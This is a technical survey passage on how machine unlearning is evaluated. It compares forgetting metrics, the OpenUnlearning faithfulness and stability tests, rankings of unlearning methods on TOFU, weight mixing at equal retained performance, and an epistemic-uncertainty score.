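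Alkhatib and colleagues also object that closeness in parameters is weak evidence of similar behaviour. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, changing the parameters by at most 2% in relative size, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points. This is a good reason not to measure unlearning by distance between parameters. The objection doesn't apply to Dolgova and colleagues, who compare responses to images, or to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, although Alkhatib and colleagues direct it at that definition. If no set of parameters is much more likely under unlearning than under retraining, no set of outputs can be, because the parameters determine the outputs. The definition guarantees outputs like a retrained model's, but those outputs may still be undesirable.

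They also point out that a developer can forge a training history that appears to exclude someone's data. An outsider can check a claim about outputs without trusting any such history. Forgery makes it harder to prove deletion to others, but it doesn't affect researchers who train both models themselves.

An output guarantee covers only one model, on inputs like those in the sample. Further training produces a new model, and by the one-step result, two models that passed the same test may then behave differently. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that guarantees can fail when inputs change, and they call protection against attacks on the weights a necessary complement to output control. How much internals matter therefore depends largely on what happens to the model next. A company that serves a fixed classifier and repeats the output test after each update has little reason to match the features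 of a retrained model. If it releases the weights or uses the model as the starting point for other tasks, testing outputs on the day of deletion is not enough. Matching features on one set of images is not enough either, as the influence unlearning results on the flower photographs showed.

### Do the image results carry over to language models?

The one-step result is the easiest to extend to language models. Their output layer is also linear, so the formula holds if each $x_i$ is a position in a text instead of an image. But developers usually fine-tune more than that layer, and the result doesn't cover updates that change the representations.

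The experiments are harder to transfer because they require a fixed set of classes and 20 retrained models, and retraining a large pretrained model that many times is not feasible. All three studies of internal features cover only image classifiers, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* leaves language models to future work.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's outputs can change again after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues saw forgotten facts return after fine-tuning on retained questions, and *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports a partial return after further deletions. In one small model, deleting a fact about the Eiffel Tower raised the loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91, and two later deletions aimed at unrelated facts lowered it to 4.85. That loss still corresponds to a probability below 1%, so the fact was far from restored. The deletions were made by editing the model directly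 instead of training it with a forgetting loss. Neither result includes a retrained model or a comparison of features, so neither shows whether a mismatch like the one in image classifiers was responsible.

TOFU would allow a proper test because retraining on it takes little compute. Researchers could train several full, retrained and unlearned copies of a small model, compare their response patterns on questions about the retained authors, and then fine-tune all the copies on a new task. They would first need to check that the full and retrained models differ in their features. A few thousand questions about invented authors may barely change what a pretrained model has learned, and retraining without a tenth of them may produce no new features that unlearning could fail to reproduce.

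## Testing the metrics and comparing methods at equal retained performance

Researchers can test a forgetting metric on models already known to have or lack certain facts. If the metric can't distinguish a model that learned a set of facts from one that never saw them, a low score after unlearning is no evidence of forgetting. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues ran this test on 12 metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, the code base used for many recent TOFU results. They also checked whether each metric's result stayed the same after later changes to the model.

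### Sixty models with known contents

The test uses Llama-3.2-1B and the 400 TOFU questions about the authors in the 10% deletion. Thirty models learned the facts about these authors from the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. Another thirty trained on the retained authors alone, or on the retained authors plus either the same 400 questions with wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. The wrong answers and celebrity biographies make the test harder, because a metric that only responds to a familiar format would score both groups alike. Each of the six training sets produced ten models, using five learning rates and two stopping points.

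Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that don't. They measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random model with the knowledge outscores a random model without it. Of the 900 possible pairs, ROUGE ranks about 711 correctly (AUC 0.79), and the truth ratio ranks about 855 correctly (AUC 0.95).

For stability, they took roughly 400 unlearned models and kept those that had lost at most 20% of their utility and that the metric in question counted as having forgotten. They then trained these models on the deleted questions for one epoch, or compressed them to 4 bits per parameter. If $m$ is the metric, with higher values meaning more knowledge, the two stability scores are

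$$R=\min\left\{1,\frac{m^{\text{after}}_{\text{retrain}}-m^{\text{before}}_{\text{retrain}}}{m^{\text{after}}_{U}-m^{\text{before}}_{U}}\right\},\qquad Q=\min\left\{1,\frac{m^{\text{before}}_{U}}{m^{\text{after}}_{U}}\right\}.$$

Suppose relearning raises the metric from 0.3 to 0.5 on the retrained model and from 0.3 to 0.7 on the unlearned one. Then $R=0.5$, and the faster recovery suggests that the metric had missed some remaining knowledge. If compression alone raises the metric from 0.2 to 0.4, $Q=0.5$. (The paper labels "before" and "after" the other way round. That makes no difference to $R$, but it would turn $Q$ upside down and reward a metric that jumps after compression.)

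The overall score in the table is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and stability, and stability is the harmonic mean of $R$ and $Q$. Min-K% and Min-K%++ are membership-inference scores.

| Metric | Faithfulness (AUC) | Compression ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
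| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength came first. To compute it, researchers find the smallest $k$ for which the model, given the first $k$ tokens of the trained answer, completes the rest exactly. The score is $1-k/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so a model that needs three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7. Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the true tokens before each one.

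The metrics' ranking depends heavily on how much stability counts. On faithfulness alone, the truth ratio ranks first and Min-K% ties for second with another membership score. When stability also counts, both membership scores rank near the bottom because their values often rise after compression.

I would be wary of reading $Q$ purely as a property of the metric.

If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding them to 4 bits can undo the change and bring the facts back. A metric that was low before rounding and high afterwards is then correct for both models, but it still gets a low $Q$. That score is fair if the metric is meant to show whether knowledge has left the model, and less fair if it is only meant to describe current outputs.

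The faithfulness test also includes only models that were trained either fully on the facts or not at all, whereas an unlearned model usually falls somewhere in between. All 60 models share one architecture and one benchmark, so a difference between 0.92 and 0.93 means little.

Chen, He and colleagues (*Open-MMUnlearning*, 2026) repeated the exercise with 13 metrics on models that process images as well as text. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, had the best overall score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test behind TOFU's forget quality was the most faithful but less stable. These results don't contradict the earlier ranking, because their software doesn't support extraction strength, but they suggest that the best metric may depend on the kind of model.

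### How the choice of metrics reverses a ranking

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods, with 27 tuning runs each. Their forgetting score combines four of the better metrics and always rises with more forgetting. Their privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership attacks match those on the retrained model. Their utility score combines model utility with fluency. Of the methods in the table, UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions with the old answer's score lowered, and AltPO trains it towards plausible invented answers. The last two columns are harmonic means, with ranks in brackets.

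| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4, tied) | 0.76 (2) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4, tied) | 0.69 (4) |
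| IDK | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4, tied) | 0.14 (8) |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |

When privacy is excluded from the score, gradient difference moves from last place to first, and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. The paper reports 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but that model's forgetting and utility scores give 0.47 without privacy. At 0.47, it ranks below six of the eight methods that are supposed to imitate it, because they forget more than it does. This is a reason to distrust the ranking without privacy.

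The tuning probably contributed to the low privacy scores. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, since a developer normally has no retrained model to compare against. This favours settings that forget too much, so NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may reflect the tuning as much as its loss function.

### Mixing the original and unlearned weights

Even with a good metric, a comparison can stall when one method forgets more and another retains more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed bringing every method to the same retained performance first. They call this step "calibration", but it has nothing to do with a model's confidence. For original weights $\theta_0$ and unlearned weights $\theta_U$, they form

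$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_U,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and search for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the retained score above a fixed share of its original value, 90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for the smaller Phi-1.5. Then they compare how much each mixed model still knows about the forget set. All scores are extraction strengths.

As an invented example, suppose the original model scores 0.80 on both retained and deleted questions. Method A lowers these to 0.20 and 0.00, and method B to 0.60 and 0.10. A forgets more, but at a high price. With a 90% requirement, both mixed models must score 0.72 on retained questions. If scores change in a straight line with $\alpha$, method A reaches that level at $\alpha=0.08/0.60=0.13$ and method B at $\alpha=0.08/0.20=0.40$. Their scores on the deleted questions are then

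$$\text{A: }0.80-0.13\times0.80\approx0.69,\qquad \text{B: }0.80-0.40\times0.70=0.52 .$$

B now ranks above A. Under the straight-line assumption, the comparison depends only on how much forgetting a method achieves per point of retained performance lost, which is $0.80/0.60=1.3$ for A and $0.70/0.20=3.5$ for B.

Wang and colleagues found a larger reversal when they deleted 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B:

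| Model | Retained score | Score on deleted authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| Gradient ascent, unmixed | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO, unmixed | 0.499 | 0.089 |
| Gradient ascent, mixed | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| NPO, mixed | 0.721 | 0.110 |

Gradient ascent had forgotten everything, including what it should have kept. Mixing restored the retained answers, but also most of the deleted ones. With NPO, nearly all the deleted answers stayed forgotten after mixing. If the score had changed linearly along the path, the mixed NPO model would have scored about 0.55 at that level of retention, so the deleted answers disappeared much earlier along the path than the retained ones. Retention is only roughly equal, since NPO's 0.721 is below the required 0.745, but the difference is too small to explain the gap of 0.59 between the methods.

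The reversal did not occur in every setting. Before mixing, gradient ascent had the lower score on deleted authors in all six combinations of two models and three deletion sizes. After mixing, NPO had the lower score in three of the six, and in five when the answers were paraphrased. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of gradient ascent's good scores on the exact wording come from overfitting.

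The results were also sensitive to settings. For the version of gradient difference that penalises divergence from the original model, raising the retain weight from 7 to 10 cut the mixed score on deleted authors from 0.54 to 0.10. In the main comparison, ordinary gradient difference scored 0.34 with a retain weight of 2. With a weight of 4, it scored 0.09, which would have put it ahead of NPO.

### What later work changed

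In 2024, Wang and colleagues concluded that gradient ascent with a retain term (gradient difference) was more promising than its reputation suggested, and that NPO often stopped forgetting too early. Later results do not clearly support either conclusion. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference forgot far more than the retrained model had, so it ranked last when privacy was counted. NPO also forgot more than the retrained model, so it did not stop too early there. Li and colleagues describe a different weakness in NPO-based methods, which move probability to answers with related meanings, so their forgetting is often superficial.

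Wang and colleagues' preference for extraction strength has held up better, though they used a different test. They computed five metrics before and after four interventions, including jailbreak prompts and relearning, and preferred metrics whose scores before and after were closely correlated. A consistently wrong metric could pass this test without measuring knowledge at all. Dorna and colleagues used the 60 models to check whether the metrics did measure knowledge, and extraction strength still ranked first.

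They also object to using extraction strength alone, because it never penalises a model for forgetting more than retraining would. It also depends on exact wording, so a model that still states a fact in other words can score close to zero.

Mixing equalises only an average over 400 held-out questions, so two mixed models with the same average may have lost different answers. The mixed model is also a different model from the unmixed one. If a developer releases the unmixed model, its users get that model's side effects, not those measured after mixing.

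### Substitutes for the retrained model

Mixing needs no retrained model because it uses the original as its standard. But *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning" for language models, argues that a test cannot establish unlearning if it only checks whether the model fails to answer. It says such tests favour methods designed to block answers, so researchers who optimise for them end up with better blocking. Researchers use substitutes because they can rarely retrain a large language model for each test.

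The most common test setup is to fine-tune a pretrained model on invented data, as in TOFU, where repeating the fine-tuning without some of the invented authors gives a true reference. These tests are fast enough for large comparisons. *OpenUnlearning* reports that an experiment with the 1B model takes about 15 minutes. However, the reference covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning. A fact from pretraining may occur in thousands of documents, in many forms, alongside other facts that imply it, so removing a recently learned biography is weak evidence that the same method can remove such a fact.

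Retraining a small model from scratch gives a complete reference because it covers everything the model learned from the first training step. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 21 approximate methods for image classifiers with full retraining. It varied what was deleted, such as part of a class, the images the model fitted best, or poisoned images. Methods that worked in one scenario often failed in another, and no single metric captured forgetting, utility and efficiency. Researchers can also retrain many copies of a small network and compare confidence and internal features, as Dolgova and colleagues did. These small-scale experiments can't show whether the same side effects occur in a pretrained model thousands of times larger.

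Comparing the unlearned model with the original, which is always available, shows exactly which answers, probabilities and features have changed, but not which of those changes retraining would also have caused. On retained questions, the comparison therefore gives an upper estimate of collateral forgetting. On the forget set, a developer can tell from it that the model has changed, but not whether it has changed enough. The related texts that Jia and colleagues generated help to find leftover knowledge, but they don't establish how much change is enough either. Wu and Lim's measure of progress does, but it requires a retrained model.

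A developer could reasonably choose an unlearning method by testing on invented data, then compare the unlearned model's answers about retained knowledge with the original model's. But she would still have no estimate of how much information remains in the unlearned model that a retrained model would lack.

### Random seeds and an early uncertainty score

A single retrained model is an uncertain reference, since another seed would have produced a slightly different one. Most of the comparisons above don't account for this. Dorna and colleagues varied the texts, learning rates and training lengths of their 60 models, but report no spread between seeds for the eight unlearning methods, so SimNPO's lead over RMU, 0.53 to 0.52, could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also give one value per setting. SimNPO's results varied widely over five seeds in the earlier TOFU test, which suggests that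 the spread behind such single values may be large.

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, did repeat their experiments, with 20 random initialisations per dataset. They wanted a score that needs neither a retrained model nor an attack. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to missing knowledge, and they estimate it from the size of the gradients on the forget set $F$:

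$$i(\theta;F)=\frac1{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\bigl\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad \text{efficacy}=\frac{1}{i(\theta;F)} .$$

When a model has learned an example well, its error on that example is small, so the gradient is close to zero and the efficacy score is high. A lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting, despite the name.

For example, in a classifier with two labels and one input of length one, the gradient's length is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The score is 10,000 at $p=0.99$, 4 at $p=0.5$ and 1.02 at $p=0.01$. A model that is sure of the wrong label therefore gets a better score than an undecided model, even though the undecided model is more uncertain.

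Becker and Liebig tested on small image classifiers whether forgetting always lowers the score and whether a lower score always means a less successful membership attack. Neither held for Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts every recorded training update that involved a deleted image. As they deleted more images, the score rose while the attack became less successful. The method also reduced accuracy on retained handwritten digits from 100% to between 11% and 19% once they deleted ten or more images. They concluded that the score may suit only methods that move a model towards the retrained one, which is hard to verify without retraining.

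For a single deleted image, the score ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$ across the original models, because dividing by a gradient close to zero greatly magnifies tiny differences between training runs. The spread was smaller with larger forget sets, so the score is least reliable when a person asks a company to delete one photograph.

### Calibration and decision rules are missing

None of these evaluation suites measures calibration or decision rules. *OpenUnlearning* includes probabilities and truth ratios but does not compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. Wang and colleagues' five metrics, the metrics listed in *Open-MMUnlearning* and those described in *MUBox* do not make this comparison either. A method could therefore rank first in all of these suites while making a model badly underconfident on retained questions or more dependent on a shortcut.

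Calibration would be easy to add to any benchmark that has answer options and a retrained model. Researchers could report the difference in ECE and Brier score between the unlearned and retrained models, separately for retained and deleted items. Decision rules need more preparation because they have no established metric. Researchers could use the 60-model design to develop one. They would train one group of models on data with a planted shortcut and another on the same data without it, then check whether a proposed measure separates the groups. Shukla and Modi's shortcut share has not been tested this way, and the test would be worth running before anyone uses the measure to rank unlearning methods.
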